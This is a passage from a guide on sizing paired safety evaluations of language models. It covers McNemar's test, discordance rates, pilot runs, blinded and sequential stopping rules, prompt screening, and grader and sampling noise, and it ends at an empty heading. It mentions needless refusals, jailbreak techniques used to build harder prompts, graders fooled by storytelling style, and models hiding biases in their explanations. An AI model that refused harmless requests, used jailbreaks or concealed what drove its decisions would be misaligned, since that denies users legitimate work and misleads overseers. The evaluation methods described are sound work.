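The entry for R appears to be wrong. R Documentation's *Power calculation for two proportions (same sample sizes)* defines the result of pwr.2p.test as the number of observations "per sample", and Ford uses it to get about 393 per group for h = 0.2, which is 2 × 7.85 / 0.2². In Kotawala's example, pwr.2p.test should therefore return about 1,471, and multiplying that by 0.7 would give the correct answer. The same package's pwr.p.test, which compares one group with a fixed value, leaves out the 2.

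The halving error is real, but the source is a single-author workshop paper, and its list of affected tools needs checking. An evaluator can test a calculator by entering h = 0.2 with 80% power and a two-sided 5% level. If the answer is about 393, the evaluator can safely multiply the calculator's results by 1 − ρ. If it is about 197, the evaluator has to double them first. Connor's formula with an estimate of ψ is simpler because it avoids h altogether.

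#### Where 197 conversations came from

Kotawala leaves open whether published evaluations contain this mistake, but one recent sample size matches the smaller formula. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a safety layer that detects signs of self-harm or violence in a conversation and guides the model's response. They compared two language models with and without the layer, and psychologists judged whether each response escalated the situation properly. They planned for McNemar's test with h = 0.20, 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, and concluded they needed at least 197 conversations involving risk for each model.

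The methods section doesn't give a formula, but 7.85 / 0.2² is 196.2, which rounds up to 197. The calculation omits the discordance rate, which is needed to size McNemar's test. An h of 0.2 is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 60%, and detecting that ten-point difference with 197 pairs requires a discordance rate of about 25% or lower. If the responses with and without the layer had been unrelated, about half the paired verdicts would have differed and the study would have needed 390 pairs. The figure of 197 is therefore an upper bound, as the researchers described it, only if the paired verdicts were fairly strongly correlated.

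In McNemar's test, n is the number of pairs, and each pair here consists of two conversations. The study ended up with 499 conversations involving risk across two models and two settings, so there were at most about 125 pairs per model on average.

None of this undermines the main result, because the improvements were large. The estimated share of proper escalations rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. With 125 pairs and the highest discordance rates those figures allow, the MDEs would be about 17 and 23 points, well below the estimated rises of 25.6 and 59.2 points. A one-point change would have been far below these MDEs. The estimated shares come from a Bayesian model that also accounts for differences between the psychologists, not from McNemar's test.

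Cohen's conventional labels can also mislead in safety evaluations, because a "small" effect can be a change that a developer is unlikely to consider small. Ford lists h = 0.2 as a "small" effect. For a model that refuses 98.5% of harmful prompts, a fall of that size would take the refusal rate to about 95.1%. Compliance would more than triple, from 15 harmful requests per thousand to 49.

### Checking the resolution of published comparisons

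A reader can use the same formulas to work out how small an effect a finished evaluation could detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) tests whether models answer questions about long videos better when the few frames they are given are chosen by relevance rather than spaced evenly. The two methods gave different results on 37 of 200 questions, 22 favouring relevance and 15 favouring even spacing. The gain from relevance was therefore 3.5 points, less than the MDE of 8.5 points. The quick formula gives the same MDE: 2.8√(0.185/200) = 0.085.

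Across four comparisons of this kind, Lin's MDEs ranged from 8.3 to 10.4 points, while claimed gains in this area are typically one to five points. At a discordance rate of 18.5%, detecting a five-point gain would take about 580 questions, and detecting a one-point gain would take about 14,500. When Lin ran the full set of 900 questions, the 3.5-point gain shrank to 1.2 points. He then drew thousands of random subsets of 200 questions from the full results. The difference had the opposite sign from the full-set difference in 35.8% of the subsets, and only 2.8% of the subsets gave a significant result.

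If a paper gives a 95% confidence interval but not the discordant counts, the MDE is about 1.43 times half the interval's width, since 2.80 / 1.96 = 1.43. Lin's interval for the full set runs from −1.7 to 4.1 points, a half-width of 2.9, so the MDE was about 4.1 points. The full set had four and a half times as many questions, which roughly halved the MDE.

A stated MDE depends on the discordance rate used to calculate it. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of reducing bias in AI graders, gives an MDE of about four to five points for 400 paired items and 40 to 50 discordant pairs. The quick formula gives 4.4 to 5.0 points. The paper describes 40 to 50 as the number of discordant pairs required for the test to reach significance. This could mislead readers, because with 400 items, fewer discordant pairs would give a smaller MDE, as long as there were at least about eight.

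*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that language models do not mention in their explanations, assumed that 20% of its pairs would be discordant. It estimated an MDE of roughly four to five points for 1,000 to 2,000 pairs at a strict α of about 0.001. The observed discordance rate was between 5% and 20%. At 5%, the MDE for 2,000 pairs would be about two points, half what the 20% assumption gives. This helps explain how the study could report effects as small as 1.5 points, though an effect below the MDE can also reach significance by chance.

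Kotawala applied a stricter standard to leaderboards. He calls a gap between two models "resolved" if the benchmark has at least as many questions as a new study would need to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. By this standard, 11 of the 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard were unresolved, including all seven gaps of two points or less. All 23 gaps above five points were resolved. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were also unresolved, even though that benchmark has 12,032 questions.

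A gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be resolved, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so an unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. HellaSwag, for instance, had only about half the questions needed to resolve the borderline gap between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single comparison his measure adds no information to the p-value. It is also calculated from the observed gap, which may be far from the true one. The δ used to plan an evaluation should be the smallest difference that would affect a decision, not the difference that an earlier evaluation found.

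To check the sample sizes, Kotawala took three pairs of models from the leaderboard, resampled the prescribed number of questions 1,000 times and ran McNemar's test on each sample. The test rejected the null hypothesis between 79.6% and 82.7% of the time, close to the intended 80%. The gaps between the paired models were 6.3 to 10.1 points, so this result supports the formula for ordinary benchmarks more than for safety evaluations with very few discordant pairs. The exact calculation, which averages over the possible values of d, is safer for those evaluations.

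### Choosing the error rates

Ford gives the conventional limits as 5% for a false alarm and 20%, four times as high, for a missed effect, and describes the false alarm as the more serious error. That ranking makes sense for a scientist who doesn't want to announce a false discovery. But when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, a false alarm may only add a few days of testing. If the evaluation misses a loss of safety and the model is released, every user gets the less safe model.

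The table gives the number of prompts for the running example (ψ = 2% and δ = 1 point) under different error rates.

| Test | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a one-point loss | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 5% | 20% | 1,570 |
| One-sided | 5% | 20% | 1,230 |
| One-sided | 20% | 5% | 1,230 |
| One-sided | 10% | 10% | 1,310 |
| Two-sided | 5% | 10% | 2,100 |
| One-sided | 5% | 5% | 2,160 |

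A one-sided test needs about 1,230 prompts whether the false-alarm rate is 5% and the miss rate 20%, or the other way around. The choice matters even more when an evaluator can't get more prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a two-sided test at the 5% level has about 60% power to detect the one-point loss, while a one-sided test at the 20% level has about 92%.

A result at the 20% level is weak evidence, however. With 20 discordant pairs, a one-sided mid-p test would raise an alarm at a split of 12 to 8. It would be sensible to test again with new prompts or have people read the responses that changed, rather than announce that the model has become less safe. If a developer runs thirty evaluations for each release, this level would also produce about six false alarms even if nothing had changed, and reviewers might start to ignore alarms. Controlling false alarms across a family of tests requires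 a much stricter α and larger samples, as the section on separate tests in each cell explains.

A one-sided test is reasonable when a difference in only one direction would change the decision. For example, a developer who will delay a release only if the new model is less safe doesn't need to show that safety improved, and can't use a one-sided test for harm to claim that it did. A comparison between two languages needs a two-sided test, because a weakness in either language would matter.

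The evaluator has to choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing any results. Choosing it afterward, to match whichever condition did worse, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%.

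## Estimating how many verdicts will change, and adjusting the test set

To use the sample-size formulas, an evaluator has to estimate ψ, the share of verdicts that will change, before comparing the two conditions. The estimate can come from the expected safety rates, earlier prompt-by-prompt results or a trial run. Estimates from any of these sources can be wrong by a factor of two or more, so it's worth planning to correct ψ during the evaluation.

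### What the two safety rates allow

Suppose the current model gives unsafe responses to 2% of prompts, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 3%. The share of prompts whose verdict changes, ψ, can then be anywhere from 1% (the difference between the two failure rates) to 5% (their sum). Across that range, Connor's formula gives very different sample sizes for the same one-point difference.

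| How the failures overlap | ψ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails wherever the current model does | 1% | 780 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the verdicts | 2.5% | 1,950 |
| Failures are unrelated | 4.9% | 3,830 |
| The models never fail on the same prompt | 5% | 3,920 |

If two models' failures are unrelated, almost as many verdicts will change as in the worst case, because rare failures seldom fall on the same prompt by chance. Models usually share some weaknesses, so 5% is a cautious planning value and the true figure is probably lower.

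It is hard to guess how much lower. In this example, an error of 0.1 in the assumed correlation changes ψ by about half a percentage point and the required number of prompts by about 380. Kotawala shifted the correlation by 0.1 in each direction for his 40 leaderboard comparisons, and the number of unresolved gaps, originally 11, ranged from 9 to 12. All the conclusions that changed concerned gaps of four points or less, the range that matters in most safety evaluations.

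### Borrowing from earlier comparisons

A developer that kept the verdicts from its last two releases can count how many prompts received a different verdict in the second. The earlier comparison should resemble the planned one, as when a developer uses one model update to plan for the next. Kotawala found correlations between 0.45 and 0.99 among neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten, so a value of ψ from an arbitrary pair of models could be badly wrong.

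Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, tested how well such borrowing works, using agreement rates for 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Across pairs of models, agreement on the validation questions, which developers use while building a system, had a correlation of 0.99 with agreement on the separate test questions. They also used the validation results to identify 19 submissions that should have had at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best. Of these, 14 (74%) showed a significant improvement on the test questions.

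For cases without paired results, they tried to predict agreement from accuracy alone. They fitted a regression to the answers of ten strong models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

agreement = 0.41 + 0.58 × (lower accuracy) − 0.47 × (difference in accuracy).

The regression explained 97% of the variation, but it fails near the ceiling. For the scores of 99.64% and 99.69% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, the formula predicts that 1.2% of verdicts would change. The two failure rates add up to only 0.67%, which is the largest share that could change. Using the unrounded coefficients lowers the prediction to 0.6%. The published fit statistics imply a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is tolerable when ψ is 15% but too large for the prediction to be useful when ψ is 1% or 2%.

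Card and colleagues warn that the linear relationship may not hold for every dataset. As a last resort, they suggest taking a middle value between an upper and a lower bound, a default that Lachenbruch proposed in 1992 for clinical trials. In the example above, the midpoint would be ψ = 3%, which would require about 2,350 prompts.

They also show with an example how much the guess matters. With 500 questions and a true difference of two points, the test has about 25% power if the models agree on 90% of questions, but enough power if the models agree on 97.5%. In the low-power case, statistically significant differences are on average 1.9 times the true difference, which is another reason not to take δ from an earlier result.

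### What a pilot of 200 prompts can show

A pilot estimates ψ for the actual conditions, graders and prompts. If the verdict changes on four of 200 prompts, the estimate is 2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.55% to 5.04%. Both ends of the interval go into Connor's formula below.

| Value of ψ | Prompts to detect a one-point difference | Prompts to detect a three-to-one split |
|---|---|---|
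| 0.55% (lower end) | impossible, since δ can't exceed ψ | 5,700 |
| 2% (estimate) | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 5.04% (upper end) | 3,950 | 620 |

The upper end is the cautious choice if the plan assumes a fixed difference, and the lower end is the cautious choice if it assumes a fixed split. For a one-point difference, a compromise is to use the one-sided 80% upper limit, about 3.3%, which gives 2,620 prompts.

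A pilot with no changed verdicts doesn't show that ψ is negligible. After 0 changes in 200 prompts, the upper end of the 95% interval for ψ is still 1.8%. At that value, detecting a one-point difference would require more than 1,400 prompts.

The precision of a pilot depends mainly on the number of changed verdicts in it. With 20 changes in 1,000 prompts, the interval narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%, and the required number of prompts to between about 960 and 2,410. But a pilot of that size is nearly two thirds as large as the evaluation it was supposed to help plan, so it would be better to count its prompts towards the final result.

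### Resetting the number of prompts partway through

A blinded sample-size review does this. Partway through the evaluation, the evaluator counts how many verdicts have changed, without finding out which condition is doing better, and uses the count to reset n. Schepers and colleagues worked out the method for McNemar's test because the number of discordant pairs in their glaucoma trial was hard to predict. Applied to prompts, the procedure is as follows:

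1. Fix δ, α, the power and the largest affordable number of prompts in advance.
2. Run a first batch of n₁ prompts under both conditions and count only the total number of changed verdicts, d₁.
3. Estimate ψ as d₁/n₁, and calculate the split that the chosen difference would imply, θ = 1/2 + δ/(2ψ).
4. Find the smallest second batch that brings the conditional power up to the target. Conditional power is the probability that the final test will reject, given d₁ and averaged over the number of further changes that the second batch might produce.
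5. Run the second batch, reveal the directions, and apply McNemar's test once to all the prompts.

Suppose an evaluator planned 1,570 prompts on the assumption that ψ = 2%, and counts the changed verdicts after running 500. If 20 have changed, the estimate of ψ is 4% and the required total rises to about 3,140 prompts. If only six have changed, the estimate is 1.2% and about 940 prompts are enough. These totals come from Connor's formula, and the exact test would need somewhat more. An evaluator who can't run the new total finds this out before running the remaining prompts, and can calculate the MDE for the number they can run.

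Schepers and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials in each of several settings. With ψ = 20%, a 15-point difference and a target of 80% power, the achieved power ranged from 83.0% to 85.5%. When the true discordance rate was 17.5% or 30% and the split stayed the same, power was still about 84%.

The review made the trials somewhat larger than the 72 patients they would have needed if ψ had been known exactly. They averaged 96 patients when the review came after 15 patients and 79 when it came after 60, because an early count is noisy and sometimes leads to a much larger second stage than necessary. The expected number of discordant pairs was 3 at the earlier review and 12 at the later one. With ψ = 2%, an evaluator would have to run 150 prompts to expect 3 discordant pairs and 600 to expect 12, so a review after the first hundred prompts would be too early.

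The simulations measured only power, but the paper proves that the false-alarm rate stays at or below α. The total d counts changed verdicts regardless of direction, so setting n from d leaves b with the same fair-coin distribution under the null hypothesis as in a fixed-size evaluation.

The proof fails if the evaluator sees the direction of the difference. An evaluator who knows the update is slightly behind could add prompts until the gap became significant. Even one extra test halfway through, with both tests at the 5% level, raises the false-alarm rate to about 8%. Five equally spaced tests raise it to about 14%.

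To keep the direction hidden, the software should print only n₁ and d₁. A dashboard that displays the safety rate of each condition would reveal it, since the difference between the rates is (b − c)/n. The prompts should also run in random order, because a first batch of only weapons questions could have a very different ψ from the rest.

### Stopping early when the answer is already clear

A developer may want to look at the direction after all, so that it can stop testing and start repairs if an update is plainly less safe. Group-sequential designs allow a few scheduled looks and demand much stronger evidence at the early ones. One widely used rule follows the approach that O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979. At a look with a share t of the planned data, the evaluation stops if

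p < 2(1 − Φ(z_α/2/√t)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For α = 5%, the threshold is 0.00009 a quarter of the way through, 0.0056 halfway and 0.05 at the end.

In the running example, an interim analysis after half of the 1,570 prompts would include about 16 changed verdicts. A split of 14 to 2 (exact p = 0.004) would stop the run, but a split of 13 to 3 (p = 0.021) would not. If the true split is three to one, an evaluation with 16 changes at that point has about a one in five chance of stopping.

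Using the full 5% at the end makes this rule slightly too lenient, because the earlier look already adds some chance of a false alarm. With one look halfway, the overall false-alarm rate is about 5.2%. The exact O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for two looks, 0.0052 and 0.048, keep the rate at 5% and increase the maximum sample by only about 1%.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* used the formula above for a problem where stopping early saves a lot of money. Its pipeline looks for unmentioned biases in a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications. One language model proposes attributes to test, such as gender or formal writing, and another writes two versions of each application that differ in that attribute. The two versions form a pair for McNemar's test. The pipeline tested 30 to 190 attributes per model, with a maximum of between 766 and 2,500 pairs per attribute, and 5% to 20% of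 the pairs were discordant. Dividing α by the number of attributes gave each test a threshold between about 0.0003 and 0.0016.

Each test began with 200 applications and grew in four to six stages. With 2,500 applications available, no effect could have reached significance at the first stage, because the threshold was so strict that even 40 discordant pairs all favouring the same version would not have met it. The pipeline could also stop a test for futility, dropping an attribute if, after at least 25 discordant pairs, simulations put the chance of eventually reaching significance below 1%. Futility stopping can't create false alarms, but it can occasionally miss a real effect. Together, the stopping rules saved about a third of the cost of testing everything in full.

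Results from a run that stopped early may overstate the effect, because a run is more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated it. The paper marks such results with an asterisk. Its reported effect sizes are more likely to be too high than too low, because strict thresholds favor effects that happened to look large, as Card and colleagues explain. The paper calls these sizes lower bounds because its thresholds suppress borderline findings, but that only makes the number of biases found an undercount.

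A third of the paper's 52 reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though all 52 passed a much stricter test. The likely cause is the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two versions as separate groups, ignoring their pairing. For a six-point effect in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the standard error implied by the p-value is about half the one implied by the interval.

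#### Tests that allow a look at any time

Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator check the result after every prompt and stop at any time. In the betting version, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at even odds on the direction of each changed verdict. If the conditions are equally safe, no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α units is then at most α. For α = 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the gambler's money reaches 20 units. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer graded samples, uses the same rule.

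Suppose the gambler always stakes half the money on the update being less safe. Each change from refused to complied multiplies the money by 1.5, and each change the other way halves it. Prompts with matching verdicts leave it unchanged. After a split of 15 to 5, the gambler has 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7 units, too little to reject, although the ordinary exact test gives p = 0.041. One more change towards compliance would bring the total to 20.5.

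This is a one-sided test. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, runs a second series of bets in the opposite direction. If the test rejects when either series reaches 20, the false-alarm rate can reach 10%, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a threshold of 40. The paper recommends this betting approach because evaluations with a charge for each query often end when the budget runs out or a provider withdraws a model. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) uses similar bets so that researchers can collect more data for undecided comparisons without raising the false-alarm rate.

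This freedom requires more prompts. On the MMLU-Pro comparisons, Kotawala found that using an anytime-valid threshold multiplied the required number of questions by 2.15. At that rate, the running example would need about 3,400 prompts for 80% power. Some runs finish much sooner. In his simulations of a pair that needed 2,362 questions with a fixed-size test, the bets reached the threshold after anywhere from about 1,000 to 5,000 questions.

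*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a Bayesian framework for ending an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, and argues that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the reason for stopping. The framework suits an evaluator who wants to estimate how safe a model is, but it doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays at α.

For a single release decision, a blinded review is usually the best choice because it addresses the main uncertainty, ψ, and has few drawbacks. One or two scheduled looks are worth adding if a clearly unsafe result would end testing. Anytime-valid tests are better suited to monitoring with no planned end, such as a nightly comparison of a deployed system with its previous version.

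### Choosing prompts whose verdicts are likelier to change

An evaluator can look for more informative prompts instead of adding more. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) argues that the most useful prompts are those a model passes about half the time. It uses the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the probability of passing, p, depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the prompt's difficulty.

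The Rasch model shows why borderline prompts help. If a model's ability falls by a small amount s, its chance of passing a prompt falls by about s × p(1 − p). If the two responses are otherwise independent, the chance that the verdicts differ is about 2p(1 − p). Putting these into n ≈ 7.85ψ/δ² gives

n ≈ 15.7 / (s² × p(1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prompt the model passes half the time and 0.0196 for one it passes 98% of the time, so the evaluation needs about 13 times as many of the easier prompts. This assumes the change in ability affects every prompt alike. A new filter for weapons questions, for example, would break that assumption.

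Research on choosing test items has mostly aimed at ranking models cheaply:

- *DualEval* (2026) selected the 10% of items with the most Fisher information, a measure of how sharply an item distinguishes models of similar ability. The rankings from these items had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the rankings from the full data.
- *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) also selected items by Fisher information, and found that the resulting rankings agreed better with a reference ranking than those from other selection methods.
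- *DISCO* (2025) picks items on which models disagree, and describes disagreement as a simpler and more effective guide than how representative an item is.

Ranking models correctly is easier than measuring a safety rate, because a selected test set can preserve the models' order while greatly changing the gaps between them.

Borderline safety prompts may also be hard to find. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. OR-Bench-Hard is one ready-made source, which *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes as the part of a larger benchmark closest to the safety decision boundary. Its prompts are harmless requests that look harmful, so it can test for needless refusals but not for compliance with dangerous requests.

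Wang and colleagues write new prompts when existing ones are too easy or too hard. Their search program combines plain requests with techniques that make them harder, including 397 jailbreak methods, and favors combinations that the target model passes about half the time. To build their standard set, they ran each candidate prompt 40 times on each of nine reference models and kept it if at least one model passed it 20% to 80% of the time.

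#### What happens when screening triples ψ

Suppose, as in the running example, that ψ = 2% in a large pool of prompts and three quarters of the changes are towards compliance. Screening identifies a fifth of the pool as borderline, and ψ is 6% among those prompts. If three quarters of the changes there are also towards compliance, the difference is three percentage points, and detecting it takes about 520 borderline prompts instead of 1,570 from the whole pool.

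How many prompts screening saves depends on how the verdict changes split between the two directions. If the borderline prompts change verdict mostly because the models' answers vary from run to run, the split will be closer to even. With a 60-to-40 split, the difference is only 1.2 points and the evaluator needs about 3,270 prompts, twice as many as without screening. In this example, screening reduces the number of prompts needed only if the split stays above about 64 to 36, so a higher ψ alone doesn't show that screening worked.

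#### Getting back to the original population

The three-point difference applies only to the borderline prompts. Across the whole pool the difference is still one point, so a developer who reported three points as the overall loss of safety would exaggerate it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) makes the same point about removing questions that a model may have seen in training, since the remaining questions may not represent the original benchmark.

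The evaluator can recover the overall difference by reweighting the results if they also test some of the other prompts. In the example, the difference is three points on the borderline fifth and half a point on the rest, so the overall difference is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 point. The most efficient plan would use about 500 borderline prompts and 810 others, or 1,310 in total. The evaluator would test the weighted difference against its standard error, because an ordinary McNemar test on the combined prompts would give the borderline ones too much weight.

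That saves 17%, compared with 67% for testing only the borderline prompts, but most of the larger saving came from asking an easier question. Reweighting is more efficient when screening captures nearly all the prompts whose verdicts could change. If all of those prompts were in one third of the pool, ψ in that third would also be 6%, but 520 prompts from it would be enough to estimate the overall difference. The evaluator would still have to sample the other two thirds to check that no verdicts change there.

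#### Why the tested responses must be fresh

Screening can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose a current model and its update each have a 10% chance of responding unsafely to any of 1,000 prompts. An evaluator keeps only the 100 prompts on which the current model happened to fail, then compares those same responses with the update's. The update fails on about ten of them, so about 90 verdicts change from unsafe to safe and none change the other way. If the evaluator also generates new responses from the current model, that model fails on about ten too, and the apparent improvement disappears.

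Fresh responses don't remove every bias. Suppose instead that each model always fails on a different set of 50 prompts. If the evaluator screens with only the current model, the current model will fail on all 50 selected prompts every time, and the update will pass them all. Selecting every prompt on which either model failed would treat the two equally. Screening with other models would too, as long as they aren't closely related to just one of the two.

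Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, shows how much the choice of screening model can matter. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answers to each of 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, without the questions themselves, and removed every item that Haiku guessed correctly in at least five of eight attempts. With the questions still hidden, Haiku's accuracy on the remaining 8,128 items was 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, while GPT-5.6, which was not used for screening, scored 51.5%. Most of the other models also guessed the removed items more successfully than the remaining ones, so the screening did find something that models have in common. But a comparison of Haiku with GPT-5.6 on the remaining items would partly reflect which model was used for screening.

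An evaluator who screens prompts should finish screening before the comparison begins, record each prompt's chance of being selected, and generate new responses under both conditions. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that choosing new prompts in response to the results can undermine a stopping rule. Weighting cannot make up for leaving out a type of prompt that had no chance of selection, so the sample must include even requests that look certain to be refused if the result is to describe the whole pool.

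## Allowing for noisy graders, varying answers and related prompts

The sample-size formulas treat every changed verdict as a difference between the two conditions and every prompt as an independent draw. But some verdicts change because the grader made a mistake or the model happened to answer differently, and prompts built from one template tend to change together. All three usually raise the number of prompts an evaluation needs. A grader that treats the two conditions differently is a worse problem, because it can make the result wrong at any sample size.

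### What a 1% grading error costs

Suppose the grader gives the wrong label to 1% of responses, at random. In the running example, 20 of 1,000 prompts truly change verdict, split 15 to 5, and the errors hide almost none of these. But each of the other 980 prompts has two labels that could be wrong, so about 19 of them appear to change when nothing did. For an error rate e,

observed ψ = ψ[(1 − e)² + e²] + (1 − ψ) × 2e(1 − e)

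observed δ = δ(1 − 2e).

With e = 1%, the observed ψ is 3.9% and the observed difference is 0.98 points. The false changes go equally in both directions, so the split between the two directions falls from 75:25 to about 63:37. Connor's formula then gives about 3,190 prompts, twice the original 1,570.

The cost depends heavily on which responses the grader gets wrong.

| Grading errors | Observed ψ | Observed difference | Prompts needed |
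|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 1.00 points | 1,570 |
| Labels 10% of unsafe responses safe | 2.0% | 0.90 points | 1,920 |
| Labels 1% of safe responses unsafe | 3.9% | 0.99 points | 3,120 |
| Gets 1% of all responses wrong | 3.9% | 0.98 points | 3,190 |
| Gets 5% of all responses wrong | 11.1% | 0.90 points | 10,770 |

False flags reduce power more than missed unsafe responses do, because nearly all the responses are safe. A grader's accuracy on a test set that is half safe and half unsafe is therefore a poor guide to how many extra prompts the evaluation will need. If a pilot uses the same grader, its estimate of ψ already includes the changes caused by grading errors, so the evaluator shouldn't add them again.

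Language models used as graders can change their verdicts more often than this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of them ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) at zero. On Arena-Hard, where the grader picks the better of two answers, the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the four graders. At a temperature of 1.0, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average rate of 13.6%.

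Recognising a refusal is probably easier than ranking two answers, but Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found the same problem when grading refusals. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a grader labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. When a model produced exactly the same text twice, the grader gave the two copies different labels in 0.44% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The second figure is larger than the whole discordance rate in the running example. Larsen left the grader at its default temperature, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

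Ayyagari recommends running a grader at least five times. Grading instability is concentrated in a few difficult cases, so repetition helps less than it would if errors were independent. Ayyagari's main grader changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once. With independent errors, a majority vote of three gradings would cut a 1% error rate to 0.03%, but if a grader mislabels a response 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time. Repetition also can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

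When unsafe responses are rare, human review is a better remedy. People can relabel every pair in which the grader flagged at least one response, without knowing which condition produced which response. In the example, this means relabeling about 49 pairs per 1,000 prompts. If the reviewers are accurate, this removes the false flags and brings the number of prompts needed back to about 1,580.

### When the grader's errors depend on the condition

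These calculations assume that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate under both conditions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that shows what happens otherwise. If q₁ is the chance that the grader labels a safe response safe, and q₀ the chance that it labels an unsafe response unsafe, then

graded safety rate = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true safety rate + (1 − q₀).

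If neither q₀ nor q₁ changes between conditions, the last term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so it is smaller but keeps its sign if the grader is better than chance. If q₀ or q₁ does change, the evaluation can show a difference that doesn't exist.

Suppose both conditions give safe responses to the same 98% of prompts, and the grader catches every unsafe response but flags 1% of safe responses under condition A and 2% under condition B. Condition B then looks 0.98 percentage points less safe. McNemar's test would find this false difference significant about 44% of the time with 1,000 prompts and 98% of the time with 5,000, so a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion more likely.

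Writing style alone can have this effect. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in new styles without changing their meaning. The storytelling style made three safety graders miss 12 to 24 percentage points more of the unsafe responses. A fourth, LLaMA Guard, instead flagged 6 points more of the safe responses. For a model that is safe 98% of the time, a 24-point rise in misses lowers the measured unsafe rate by only about half a point, but a 6-point rise in false flags raises it by almost six points.

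*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders' accuracy also varied with the model under test, the type of attack and the category of harm. This bias can therefore affect comparisons between models, between languages, or between system prompts that change the tone of the answers.

Changing the grader between conditions is an avoidable version of the same mistake. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three open models and their next versions score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the new Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. These weren't safety tests, but a developer who compares a new release with last year's stored verdicts should regrade the old responses with the current grader.

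Lee and colleagues correct for grading errors by solving their formula for the true rate:

true safety rate = (graded safety rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

They estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In a comparison, each condition needs its own sample, since the bias comes from the difference between conditions. These samples have to be large, because estimating a false-flag rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 human-labelled safe responses per condition.

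Relabelling the flagged pairs takes less work and removes false flags directly, whichever condition they come from. It can't recover unsafe responses the grader missed, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the pairs the grader labelled safe under both conditions.

### Answers that change from run to run

Variation in a model's own answers doesn't cause false alarms, but like random grading errors it raises ψ and pulls the split towards even.

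A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always chooses its most probable next token (a word or part of one). Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order depends on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

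*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this account to He and Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that a calculation can repeat exactly for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) supports this with a test in which outputs repeated token for token when requests were sent one at a time and the cache that stores earlier computations was turned off. Evaluators who run an open model on their own hardware can use the same settings, but those who reach a model through a provider usually can't.

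*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding should therefore affect answers to flagrantly harmful requests less than answers to the borderline prompts that an evaluator might select to raise ψ.

Larsen ran each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. At 1.0, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. These figures count any change across five runs, so two runs would disagree less often. His stability scores imply disagreement on roughly 3% to 5% of prompts at temperature zero and 8% to 12% at 1.0.

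Some of that disagreement comes from having three labels. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. His models were also small and refused only 79% to 93% of the requests. Larger models that refuse nearly everything may answer much more consistently, but Larsen didn't test any.

### Running one condition twice

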